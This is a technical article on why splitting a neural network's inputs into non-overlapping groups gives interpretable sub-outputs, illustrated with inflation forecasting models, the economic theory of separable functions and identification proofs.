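# Separability and interpretable neural networks: why non-overlapping input groups give readable parts and dense networks do not

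## Dense networks and the question of what each input contributes

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs fit known data. A function is separable when it can be built from parts that each depend on their own group of inputs, for instance one part that uses only labour-market data and another that uses only prices. Most trained networks are not separable. This matters to anyone who wants to know where a prediction came from. A central bank, for example, has to explain inflation to the public as well as predict it.

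Suppose a model predicts inflation from 200 economic series, 30 of which describe the labour market (unemployment, vacancies, hours worked and so on). The model forecasts 4%, and a user asks how much of that the labour market contributed. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in a Bank of England talk titled *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow*, suggested that decision makers arguably care more about such answers than about the prediction itself. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2023), in *Dissecting UK service inflation via a neural network Phillips curve*, asked a similar question about UK service price inflation, which had risen to 6.9% in April that year. Using a neural network with some economic structure, they traced much of the rise to goods prices and input costs, the inertia of service inflation itself, and wages.

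### Models that answer directly

A linear regression answers the user at once, because it multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

```
prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀₀x₂₀₀
```

The contribution of an input is its coefficient times its value. If the coefficient on vacancies is 0.5 and vacancies stand 2 units above their average, vacancies add 1 percentage point to the forecast, whatever oil prices are doing. For the labour market as a whole, the user adds up thirty such products. (It helps to measure every input from its average. Otherwise the size of a contribution depends on where the input's scale happens to have its zero.)

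A generalized additive model, a class of model that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed, keeps the sum and gives up the straight lines. Each input gets its own curve, which the fitting procedure estimates from the data:

```
prediction = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₀₀(x₂₀₀)
```

The curve for vacancies could be nearly flat while vacancies are low and steep once they are high, so that one extra unit adds 0.1 points in a slack labour market and 0.9 in a tight one. The user reads the contribution off the curve. One small freedom remains, since adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction as it was. The usual remedy is to make each curve average zero over the data. (When the target is something like a probability, the model passes the sum through one more fixed function. Inflation needs no such step.)

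Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) write in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* that people typically read machine learning predictions this way, as a sum of contributions from the predictors. They propose instead expressing a forecast as a weighted combination of past outcomes, which points to similar episodes in history. But the user in the example asked about inputs. A regression or an additive model is already a sum of contributions from its inputs, whereas for most neural networks somebody has to construct that sum afterwards.

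### What a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward network consists of layers of calculations called units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max{0, z}, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit with this activation has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so it outputs 0.

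The units of the first layer take the data as input, the units of the second layer take the outputs of the first, and so on. The prediction is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. Without the activation, the network would be a linear regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

In a fully connected, or dense, network, every unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. Fernandez Villaverde (2025) uses this design in lecture slides as the basic example of a deep network, and forecasting comparisons regularly include it. *LGB+* (2026), a test of macroeconomic forecasting methods, includes a dense network with three hidden layers (the layers between the data and the final sum) of 400 units each. With 200 input series, this network would have 80,000 weights in its first layer and about 400,000 in total.

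None of those weights is a coefficient in the regression sense. A single series is connected to the forecast by 400 × 400 × 400 = 64 million paths. A path contributes nothing when any ReLU along it outputs zero, and whether that happens generally depends on the values of the other 199 series.

### Four inputs, wired two ways

A much smaller network illustrates the alternative. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are labour-market series, x₃ and x₄ are price series, and its single hidden layer has two units, h₁ and h₂.

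```
dense:   h₁ = ReLU(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + w₁₄x₄ + b₁)
         h₂ = ReLU(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃ + w₂₄x₄ + b₂)

split:   h₁ = ReLU(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)
         h₂ = ReLU(w₂₃x₃ + w₂₄x₄ + b₂)

both:    prediction = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂
```

The split sets four weights, w₁₃, w₁₄, w₂₁ and w₂₂, to zero and keeps them there during training. The final sum has the same form in both versions. The split network has two branches, each a subnetwork that reads only one group of inputs and passes one number, its sub-output, to the final sum. The labour market's contribution is now v₁h₁, up to an additive constant, which answers the user's question much as an additive model would. In the dense version, v₁h₁ is still a definite number, but it depends on all four inputs, and so does v₂h₂.

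Training a dense network could in principle produce the four zeros, since the split network is a special case of the dense one. But ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so the modeller has to impose them. In a deeper network, every layer needs the same pattern. If a second-layer unit takes both h₁ and h₂ as inputs, it mixes the groups despite the zeros in the first layer.

Inputs in the same branch still mix freely, as unemployment and vacancies do in h₁, so the user learns what the labour market contributed but not how much of it came from vacancies. Separating them requires smaller groups. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) presents and tests the limiting case of one input per branch, a generalized additive model in which a small network learns each input's curve. In its experiments, the model was more accurate than logistic regression and shallow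 decision trees and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape* (2023) lists forerunners from 1999 and 2007. It also points out that each subnetwork is still a black box inside, so the reader can see the curve but not how the subnetwork produces it.

A network with only one-input branches cannot represent a joint effect of two inputs. If it adds a branch for every pair, the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 200 series form 19,900 pairs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, describe training as intractable in such cases and add an input-selection layer to make it feasible.

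### Interaction

An interaction is the part of a function in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. A single ReLU unit can produce an interaction. Let x₁ measure labour-market tightness and x₃ measure energy prices, each either 0 (normal) or 1 (high). Let the predicted inflation, in percentage points above normal, be ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1).

| Labour market x₁ | Energy prices x₃ | Prediction |
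|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A tight labour market adds nothing to the prediction when energy prices are normal and a full point when they are high. When both inputs are high, the share of that point credited to the labour market depends on which input changed first. If the labour market tightens first, the whole point appears when energy prices rise. If energy prices rise first, it appears when the labour market tightens. Nothing else in the function determines how to divide the point between them. We can detect this interaction by taking the prediction with both inputs high, subtracting the two predictions with only one high, and adding back the prediction with neither high. The result would be zero without an interaction, but here it is 1.

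In the split network, that check always gives zero for one labour series and one price series, because x₁ enters only h₁, x₃ enters only h₂, and the final step only adds. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) gives the general rule that inputs can interact only if they reach a common hidden unit before the final sum. Inputs that do reach a common hidden unit usually interact, so the wiring of a dense network would by itself suggest that every input interacts with every other. A unit with n nonzero weights can imply up to 2ⁿ potential interactions, one for each subset of its inputs, and for a unit with 200 inputs that number has 61 digits.

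One can still calculate the labour market's share in a dense network, provided one adopts a rule for dividing joint effects. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) does this for trend inflation, the slow-moving part of inflation. In one version of the model, 122 indicators of the US economy enter a single dense network, whose first layer forms about 61 combinations of them. After training, Montes-Galdón sorts the indicators into nine groups and computes a Shapley value for each, which is the average difference the group makes when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the groups could be added. (In the table above, this rule would give labour and energy half a point each.) Employment receives between 41% and 52% of the rise in one measure of the trend from January 2019 to its post-pandemic peak, depending on the version of the model.

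These shares add up exactly, month by month, and are about as good an answer as a dense network allows. They also depend partly on the dividing rule, since Montes-Galdón finds sizeable interactions between indicators. For a second, forward-looking measure of the trend, the rise is attributed mainly to real activity and employment in one version of the model and mainly to money and credit in another. Neither version forecast inflation significantly better than the other, so Montes-Galdón treats the difference as model uncertainty. Two branched networks could differ in the same way, so the difference should not be attributed entirely to dense wiring.

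### Two claims about dense networks

Shapley values are one of several tools for examining a finished model, and two others are older and simpler. A variable importance score is meant to measure how much the model relies on each input. In the version from Leo Breiman's 2001 work, the analyst shuffles one input's values across the data and records how much worse the predictions become. A partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman introduced the same year, is meant to give one input a curve like those of an additive model. It shows the average prediction as that input takes each value in turn while the other inputs keep their observed values.

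*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (Goulet Coulombe, 2022) mentions both tools. This draft introduced the hemisphere neural network (HNN), an inflation model whose branches take separate groups of economic series as inputs. The draft contains two claims relevant to the user's question.

The first is that separation gives the sub-outputs their meaning. Goulet Coulombe writes that the corresponding quantities in a fully connected network are "essentially meaningless". This is the paper's central idea, and the abstract of the published version, Goulet Coulombe (2025), in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, states the positive half of it, that the architecture yields components that can be interpreted as economic quantities. A policy brief from SUERF (2023), a European forum on money and finance, likewise describes the sections of the network as parts an economist can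 extract and understand. Diebold (2022), in *"Hemisphere" Neural Networks*, welcomed the design for its easily interpreted results but called the structure "a significant restriction, not without costs", and Goulet Coulombe accepts that prices and real activity may well interact in their effect on inflation.

Goulet Coulombe makes the second claim in a footnote to the first: dense networks tend to make dense use of inputs, giving a small weight to many inputs where a sparse model would give a large weight to a few. As a result, importance scores and PDPs for the whole prediction are "rather inconclusive". "Dense" here describes both the network's wiring, which the modeller chooses, and the way the fitted model spreads weight across inputs. The two can differ, since a fully connected network could in principle put nearly all its weight on three series.

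We can examine the first claim with algebra, by working out which inputs each sub-output can depend on, given the wiring. The second claim describes a tendency, and its strength can only be measured in trained networks. The footnote gives no measurements of its own but cites *Now- and Backcasting Initial Claims with High-Dimensional Daily Internet Search-Volume Data* (Borup, Rapach and Schütte, 2021), which estimates weekly unemployment insurance claims from Google search volume.

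## What separability means: sums, products and general aggregates

The split network adds its two sub-outputs. A function can also keep two groups apart by multiplying the sub-outputs or passing both to another function. The way the sub-outputs are combined determines what "the labour market's number" can mean. In the examples below, group A holds the labour-market inputs x₁ and x₂, group B holds the price inputs x₃ and x₄, and all inputs are positive unless stated otherwise.

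```
additive:         f = g(A) + h(B)
multiplicative:   f = g(A) × h(B)
weak:             f = F(g(A), h(B))
```

F is any function of two numbers that rises when either number rises. Sums do this, and so do products of positive numbers, so the third form, which economists call weak separability, includes the other two.

### A test for each form

The partial derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the rate at which f changes when x₁ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. If f is a function of group A plus a function of group B, that rate cannot depend on the prices x₃ and x₄, so differentiating it again with respect to either one gives zero. For example, if f = x₁x₂ + x₃²x₄, its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁. Neither contains a price, so all the cross-derivatives between the groups are zero and f is additively separable. The product x₁x₂ doesn't prevent this because both of its inputs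 belong to group A.

This is the earlier check on four predictions, done with very small steps. The four-prediction check is safer for a ReLU network, which has kinks where derivatives do not exist. Passing either check everywhere guarantees that the model is a sum if the inputs fill a box, meaning that any labour-market reading can occur with any price reading.

The function f = (x₁ + x₂)x₃ is not additively separable into the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, because its cross-derivative with respect to x₁ and x₃ is 1. But log f = log(x₁ + x₂) + log x₃ is a sum, and its cross-derivatives between the two groups are zero. In general, a positive function is multiplicatively separable exactly when its logarithm is additively separable. An inflation forecast of −0.5% has no logarithm, but the corresponding price ratio, 0.995, does. Some papers, including *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu,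 2026), use "separable" only for products.

The test for weak separability compares two derivatives within one group. Let f = g + h + gh², with g = x₁x₂ and h = x₃ + x₄:

```
∂f/∂x₁ = x₂(1 + h²)     ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁(1 + h²)     ratio = x₂/x₁
∂f/∂x₃ = 1 + 2gh        ∂f/∂x₄ = 1 + 2gh        ratio = 1
```

Prices scale both labour-market derivatives by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The second ratio also does not depend on labour-market inputs, so f is weakly separable. The function is not additive, because the cross-derivative for x₁ and x₃ is 2x₂h.

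The cancellation follows from the chain rule. Every labour-market input affects f only through g, so every labour-market derivative contains the same factor ∂F/∂g. Conversely, if the ratios are constant, we can construct an aggregate by holding prices at some reference level and letting g(A) be the value of f there, as Bergstrom does in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*. Because the ratios are constant, f has the same derivative ratios as g at any other price level. Two smooth functions with positive derivatives and equal derivative ratios everywhere are increasing functions of each other, a standard result that Tyson (2013) restates in *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*. So f depends on the labour market only through g.

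Even a very small dense network can fail this test. Consider

```
f = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃)
```

While x₃ is low, both units are active and the labour-market derivatives are 3 and 4, a ratio of 3/4. Once x₃ exceeds x₁ + 3x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the derivatives are 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. The relative weight of the two labour-market series therefore depends on a price, so no single labour-market number can replace both series.

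### How much freedom each form leaves

None of the three forms determines g uniquely, because in each one a modeller can change g and adjust the rest of the model so that every prediction stays the same.

| Form | A change that leaves predictions alone | Freedom left in g | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | g + 3 and h − 3 | a constant | differences, in the units of f |
| Multiplicative | 3g and h/3 | a scale factor | percentage changes |
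| Weak | g³, with F taking the cube root first | any increasing relabelling | order only |

The next section proves the first row. The last row is much weaker than it may look, because it fixes only the order of g's values. If g takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in three successive months, then 1, 8 and 27 or 1, 2 and 50 would work equally well. A reader learns that the labour market put more upward pressure on the forecast each month, but not how much more.

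So only the additive form lets us answer the original question in percentage points. With a multiplicative model, we can say something like "labour-market conditions raised the forecast by a tenth of its value", but how many points that is depends on prices.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists worked most of this out between the 1940s and the 1960s. Frondel and Schmidt (2008), in *Separability*, credit Masazo Sono (1945) and Wassily Leontief (1947) with independently introducing the concept to deal with problems of aggregation. In *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (1947), Leontief wanted to break a relation among many variables into simpler ones. His opening example is steel, whose output depends on the labour, machinery and explosives used in coal mining, a similar list for iron mining, and everything used at the furnaces. The relation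 would be simpler if one number could represent all the coal-mining inputs. The ratio test, which economists usually name after both Leontief and Sono, determines when this is possible. Leontief gave the mathematics in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables* (1947). Sono's paper, on the demand for and supply of separable goods, did not appear in English until 1961.

In consumer theory, f is a utility function, a numerical score that ranks bundles of goods. The ratio of two of its derivatives is the rate at which a person would trade one good for another. Bergstrom gives an example where separability fails. A commuter with ten gallons of gasoline would rather have a car than a bicycle, but without gasoline would presumably prefer the bicycle. No single "quantity of vehicles" can summarise cars and bicycles for this person, because the ranking of the two depends on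 a third good, gasoline.

Separable preferences let a household split its budget into categories and then spend each allotment without considering the others. Robert Strotz described this procedure in the 1950s and called the categories budget branches. Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, credit Strotz and W. M. Gorman with reviving interest in the subject and distinguish several ideas that were conflated in the two-stage description.

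According to *Consumer Theory* (Barten and Böhm, 1982), early writers on utility thought each good had its own intrinsic utility and added these up. Gerard Debreu worked out what that assumption requires in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). If preferences are continuous, at least three groups of goods matter to the consumer, and every combination of groups is separable from the rest, then utility can be relabelled as a sum with one term per group. As *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates the theorem, the terms are unique up to a common scale factor and a separate constant for each term. Debreu's proof needs no derivatives and relies on a geometric result about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Economists still use the theorem. For example, *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025) applies it to traders who care about their trading partners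 as well as about goods.

With only two groups the conclusion fails, as Blackorby and colleagues warn in a footnote. Bergstrom's counterexample is U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², the outer function of the weakly separable example above. Here U(1, 1) and U(3, 0) are both 3, while U(3, 2) and U(8, 1) are both 17. If some relabelling of U were a sum a(x₁) + b(x₂), then:

```
a(1) + b(1) = a(3) + b(0)
a(3) + b(2) = a(8) + b(1)
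```

Adding these and cancelling gives a(1) + b(2) = a(8) + b(0), so U(1, 2) and U(8, 0) would have to be equal, but they are 7 and 8. Debreu also proved that for two goods this cancellation condition, suitably generalised to inequalities, is necessary and sufficient for additivity.

Gorman's 1968 theorem is about overlapping groups. Suppose one number can summarise food and drink, and another can summarise drink and tobacco. Then, under fairly mild conditions, food, drink and tobacco enter utility through a sum of three separate terms. The conditions matter, since *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails for a looser, "nonstrict" kind of separability. *Latent Separability* (Blundell and Robin, 2000) allows a good to enter several groups, and uses goods exclusive to one group to identify what each group contains.

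Two differences matter when applying these results to forecasting. First, economists can relabel utility because it has no units, but a forecast of 4% cannot be relabelled. The function (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) is additive by the economists' standard, because its logarithm is a sum. As an inflation forecast it contains an interaction, because the four-prediction check with inputs of 0 and 1 gives 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Having units also removes the scale factor from Debreu's uniqueness result, leaving only the constants. Second, when a model has just two groups of inputs, such as labour and prices, separability of each group does not imply a sum even after relabelling, so a modeller who adds two branches is making a further assumption. In *Separability*, Blackorby, Primont and Russell (2018) describe separability as "much weaker than additive separability".

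### Four properties that are easily confused with it

Sparsity depends on how many weights or inputs a model uses. The split network in the introduction has four zero weights. A network in which h₁ takes x₁ and x₃ as inputs and h₂ takes x₂ and x₄ also has four zero weights, so it is equally sparse, but each of its units mixes a labour-market series with a price series. A linear regression with 200 nonzero coefficients is not sparse at all, yet it is additively separable for any grouping of its inputs.

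Separability is a property of the function, so it differs from statistical independence, which is a property of the data. For example, let x₁ and x₃ be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 1 or −1, and let f = x₁x₃. Although the inputs are independent, the effect of x₁ on f reverses whenever x₃ changes sign.

The same coins show that uncorrelated (orthogonal) sub-outputs are not evidence of separation. Suppose f = x₁ + x₁x₃, with the two terms as sub-outputs. Their correlation is zero because their product is x₃, which averages zero. But the second sub-output depends on both inputs, so it overlaps with the first in x₁. Finding uncorrelated units in the last layer of a dense network therefore gives no information about which inputs those units depend on.

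Modularity means that a system consists of distinct parts with distinct jobs. For example, one network might turn all 200 series into an estimate of slack in the economy, and a second might turn that estimate into an inflation forecast. An engineer could replace the second network without changing the first. But the system still produces no separate number for the labour market, because the first network mixes the labour market series with all the others.

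### A form that excludes very little

Zhang and Apley (2023), in *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, propose a network that looks weakly separable. They single out one input x_j, let a subnetwork compress all the others into one number h, and let a second subnetwork combine the two:

```
f(x) ≈ g(x_j, h(all other inputs))
```

A reader can then plot f as a surface over x_j and h. Applying the same step to h separates out a second input, and repeating it for the remaining inputs gives d − 1 plots in total for d inputs. The outer function g need not increase with h, unlike the economists' F.

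According to their Theorem 2.1, this form with continuous g and h can approximate any continuous function on the unit box to within any tolerance at every point, whichever input is singled out. This is trivially true for two inputs, since h can pass the other input through unchanged, but the theorem as worded is false for three or more.

A counterexample is f = (1 − x₁)x₂ + x₁x₃, approximated by g(x₁, h(x₂, x₃)). Here f equals x₂ when x₁ = 0 and x₃ when x₁ = 1. As a point moves halfway round the edge of the square of possible (x₂, x₃) values, it swaps places with the diametrically opposite point, so the difference between h at the two points changes sign. Since h is continuous, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. For that pair of points, g returns the same value at any given x₁. But opposite points on the edge differ by 1 in x₂ or x₃, so f differs by 1 between them at x₁ = 0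 or x₁ = 1. The approximation is therefore off by at least ½ at one of the points, so its maximum error is no smaller than that of the constant ½.

A weaker claim, about average error, still holds, and it shows how little is ruled out by writing f as an outer function of x_j and a single number h computed from the other inputs. Let h interleave the digits of those inputs, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572. The outer function can recover both numbers from h and return whatever value f requires. This h jumps as digits change, but a continuous h can match it to any number of digits except in thin strips around the jumps, and the total volume of the strips can be made arbitrarily small. The average squared error can therefore be made arbitrarily small for any continuous f and any choice of x_j. But h is then only a code for the other inputs, and its size has no meaning that a reader could interpret.

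A filing number doesn't help with a sum, because g(A) + h(B) contains no interaction between the groups, however complicated g and h are. For the coin-flip function x₁x₃, the best possible sum is a constant, which explains none of the variation. A filing number doesn't help with the economists' weak form either, because F has to rise with g. The number would have to rank labour-market conditions in the same order as f at every price level, which is possible only if f was already weakly separable.

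So in Zhang and Apley's design most of the restriction comes from the limited size of the subnetworks and from training. They acknowledge that for some inputs h may be too complex to estimate or to plot, and they use the r² on fresh test points, the share of the variation in f that the network reproduces, to find out. Their example is the height of a wave:

```
f = x₁ sin(2πx₃/x₂ + x₄)
```

With the amplitude x₁ singled out, the test r² is 99.8%. It is noticeably lower with any of the other three singled out, and Zhang and Apley advise caution in reading those plots. The ratio test also supports singling out x₁, because the ratios among the derivatives with respect to x₂, x₃ and x₄ do not depend on x₁. For example, the derivatives with respect to x₃ and x₄ have the ratio 2π/x₂. If any other input is singled out, the ratios involving the derivative with respect to x₁ depend on that input.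 Zhang and Apley choose which input to single out by checking whether the derivatives with respect to the remaining inputs keep their proportions as that input varies, which is the ratio test in numerical form.

The test r² thus adds evidence, which the theorem cannot provide, that an h simple enough for a network of this size to learn comes close to f on average over the box. A high r² still needs a baseline for comparison. On the borehole function, a standard formula for water flow with eight inputs, a variant of the method that first sorts inputs into non-overlapping groups reaches 99.99%, but a linear regression with no interactions already reaches 94.68%. The grouping is more informative than the r². The variant puts the water levels of the two aquifers, x₄ and x₆, in a group of their own, with coefficients of −1.225 and 1.225. The true formula is (x₄ − x₆) times a function of the other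 six inputs, so the network found a multiplicative separation that is present in the formula.

It could not have found the sign or scale of that difference because, as Zhang and Apley note, one can add a constant to h or multiply h by a constant and adjust g to match. By the table above, any increasing relabelling of h would also work. Zhang and Apley also confine the method to functions such as computer simulations, where every combination of inputs in the box is meaningful. In observational data the inputs are often highly correlated, and the surface would then cover regions with hardly any data.

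## Why separate groups fix a sub-output's meaning and dense wiring does not

Goulet Coulombe's remark that the sub-outputs of a dense network are "essentially meaningless" could mean that they lack any one of three properties. A sub-output is identified if the prediction function and the data fix its value, up to a stated freedom such as an added constant. It is confined to a group if only inputs in that group can change it. And it corresponds to something in the world if, for example, the number a modeller labels "labour-market pressure" rises when firms find it harder to hire.

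A sub-output can have some of these properties without the others. If a modeller sorts the 200 series alphabetically, gives A to M to one branch and N to Z to another, and trains the network, each sub-output depends on a known list of series. The algebra below shows when it is also identified. But it corresponds to nothing economists have a name for. Additive separability can provide identification and confinement for any grouping, but correspondence depends on why the modeller chose the groups.

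### Two sums that make the same predictions

Let A stand for all the labour-market inputs and B for all the price inputs. Suppose two networks make the same predictions, and each is a sum of a function of A and a function of B. Call these functions g and h in one network and g′ and h′ in the other (the prime marks a different function, not a derivative). Then the following holds for every combination (A, B) in the support, meaning every combination that the data-generating process can produce:

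```
g(A) + h(B) = g′(A) + h′(B)
g(A) − g′(A) = h′(B) − h(B)
```

The second line is the first one rearranged so that only A appears on the left and only B on the right. If every labour-market reading can occur together with some price reading B₀, the second line holds at B₀ for every A, and its right side is always the same number, k. Then g(A) = g′(A) + k for every A, and by the first line h(B) = h′(B) − k for every B. The labour market's contribution can therefore differ between the two networks only by a constant.

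With more than two groups, the same argument works for each group in turn, if B stands for all the other inputs together.

The proof uses the support only where it pairs every labour-market reading with the same B₀. Suppose instead that only two situations ever occur. In one, the labour market is slack, energy prices are low, and the forecast is 1%. In the other, the labour market is tight, energy prices are high, and the forecast is 5%. The labour-market sub-output could account for all 4 points of the difference in one network, and the energy sub-output could account for all 4 in another, and no data could distinguish the two networks.

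The proof does not need every combination of readings to occur, though. If A₁ and A₂ both occur with B₁, and A₂ and A₃ both occur with B₂, then k is the same for all three A readings. Identification can therefore still be possible when the groups are correlated, but comparisons between distant readings may then depend on a few observations that link them.

The algebra also shows what g measures. Take the prediction f at two labour-market readings and the same prices, and the h terms cancel:

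```
f(A₁, B) − f(A₀, B) = g(A₁) − g(A₀)
```

So if moving the labour-market inputs from A₀ to A₁ raises the labour market's sub-output by 0.6, it also raises the forecast by 0.6 points, as long as prices stay fixed, at any level. Someone who could query the model but not see its weights could trace out g this way.

The proof takes f as given. Retraining the split network from a different random start, or on another year of data, gives a somewhat different f and so a somewhat different g. So although the proof rules out conflicting accounts of one model, two models can still forecast about equally well and disagree, as Montes-Galdón's two models of trend inflation did.

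### Inputs that both branches read

Now let both branches also take a set of shared inputs, C, such as the date:

```
f = g(A, C) + h(B, C)
  = [g(A, C) + k(C)] + [h(B, C) − k(C)]
```

The second line is true for any function k of the shared inputs, so the predictions do not determine how much of k belongs to each branch. They leave nothing else undetermined, because at any fixed value of C, g can change only by a constant. This follows from the earlier proof, which applies to A and B provided that all their combinations occur at that value. The constant can differ between values of C, so it is a function of C.

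If C is only the date, the ambiguity is limited. Two labour-market readings at the same date still differ by a definite number of points, but a slow trend can move from one branch to the other without changing any forecast. The hemisphere neural network has this ambiguity because all its groups include a time trend. The next section describes ways to decide which branch the trend belongs to.

Each input moved from A or B into C enlarges the set of functions that can move from one sub-output to the other. In a dense network, every last-layer unit can depend on every input, so A and B are empty and C contains every input. Then k can be any function that the earlier layers can compute.

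Take f = 2a + b², where a is a labour-market input and b is a price input, and let a = 1 and b = 2:

| | First sub-output | Second sub-output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 2a = 2 | b² = 4 | 6 |
| 5ab moved across | 2a + 5ab = 12 | b² − 5ab = −6 | 6 |

The two rows give the same prediction here and at every other value of a and b. With separate groups, only the upper row is possible (up to a constant), because the first sub-output cannot depend on b, as 2a + 5ab does. A large enough dense network can approximate either row as closely as we like, or a version with 500ab in place of 5ab. A reader who took the first sub-output to be the labour market's contribution would report 2 points from the upper row and 12 from the lower, although the forecast and the data are the same.

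Even a network with two units can make such a change exactly. For positive inputs:

```
a + b = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)
a + b = ReLU(a + 2b) − ReLU(b)
```

At a = 1 and b = 2, the sub-outputs are 1 and 2 in the first network and 5 and −2 in the second. Since the forecasts are identical, the data cannot favour either network. (A penalty on large weights, which modellers often add to training, would favour the first.)

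### Reordering and rescaling units

Neural networks also have a better-known ambiguity, which is harmless here. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves every prediction the same. So does multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z).

Swapping units changes only their numbering. Rescaling makes h₁ ten times larger but leaves the contribution v₁h₁ unchanged. Both changes are also possible inside the branches of a split network, and neither affects a branch's total, so a reader who compares contributions rather than raw unit outputs can ignore both changes. Moving 5ab from one sub-output to the other, however, changes the contributions themselves.

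Fixing the number of units may remove much of the freedom to move functions around. A ReLU unit puts a crease in the prediction function where its output switches between zero and positive. In a network with one hidden layer, if every unit's crease runs through the data and no two creases coincide, the creases usually determine the units up to order and scale. (This doesn't apply to the two networks for a + b, because their units never switch off.) So a dense network's sub-outputs can be identified, given its size. But modellers tend to choose the size for convenience, and one extra unit can bring the freedom back. For example, ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), so if a spare unit supplies z, we can replace ReLU(z) with its mirror image, ReLU(−z), which makes a different contribution.

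Even an identified unit in a dense network is not confined to one group of inputs. Calling the unit "essentially meaningless" is about right if that means its contribution can't be attributed to any particular group, but too strong if it means undefined.

### Where the names come from

The sub-outputs of the hemisphere neural network get their names from the Phillips curve, in which inflation depends on expected inflation and on the output gap, roughly how far demand exceeds what the economy can supply. Goulet Coulombe groups the series to match the terms of the curve and justifies keeping the groups apart by using its linearized form, which adds the terms. An economist who rejects the Phillips curve can accept that each sub-output correctly describes the model and still object to the name it is given.

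Even if we accept the theory, the network gives us only the gap's contribution to inflation, which is the gap multiplied by a coefficient that may change over time. A contribution of 1 point could be a gap of 2 with a coefficient of 0.5, or a gap of 4 with a coefficient of 0.25. To separate the two factors, one version of the network assumes that the coefficient depends only on time and that the gap is a fixed function of the activity data. Goulet Coulombe calls this split "merely an interpretation device", because what we can say about each factor depends on these assumptions. For instance, if inflation responds more strongly in an overheated economy, the coefficient in this version cannot capture the stronger response, so the estimated gap is larger instead.

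A sub-output can also reflect things outside its group. If employers post more vacancies when they expect prices to rise, a labour-market branch will pick up some of those expectations. The branch still uses only labour-market series, and it still adds 0.6 points to the model's output. But those 0.6 points are not an estimate of how much inflation would change if the government created more jobs.

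Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) make the same distinction in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, where they propose a test of whether a model is explainable. The test requires true claims about the model's behaviour, and they point out that a model can pass it and still be wrong about the world.

### An argument from counting

The test treats a model as a graph, with operations as nodes and the flow of data as edges. An analyst divides the graph into parts and gives each part a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim. For example, an analyst might claim that one part produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50, and support this with a derivative or an experiment that removes the part. The analyst then does the same for the way the parts combine. A model passes if valid claims cover every node and every combination and the explanation makes sense to its intended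 audience.

Merry and colleagues apply this to a regression with 10,000 coefficients. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but all anyone can say about how they combine is that 10,000 effects add up, which helps almost nobody. They suggest sorting the inputs into groups such as demographics, lab values and medications, and explaining each group before the whole. If the inputs have no meaningful groups, the model will probably remain unreadable. So an additive model can have thousands of identified contributions and still need groups. The user in the inflation example faces a milder version of this problem, because thirty separate products are less useful than one total for the labour market.

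Merry and colleagues also give the example of a dense network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and 1 output. It has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 edges. Any subset of the edges is a candidate part, so there are 2³³⁶ candidates, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. They conclude that even if some of these parts are meaningful, finding them is intractable, because a fully connected network has no natural boundaries to guide the search.

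The number of edge subsets adds little to this argument. A linear regression with 336 inputs also has 336 edges and therefore just as many subsets, yet anyone can divide it into meaningful parts. Splitting the dense network into two branches, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 8 units, leaves 176 edges and about 10⁵³ subsets. That is still far too many to search, but the modeller doesn't have to search them because they already know where the branches are. The dense network has no known boundaries, and that would be true at any size.

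A meaningful part could exist even if the search space is large. The example has only 32 hidden units, so an analyst could examine them one at a time.

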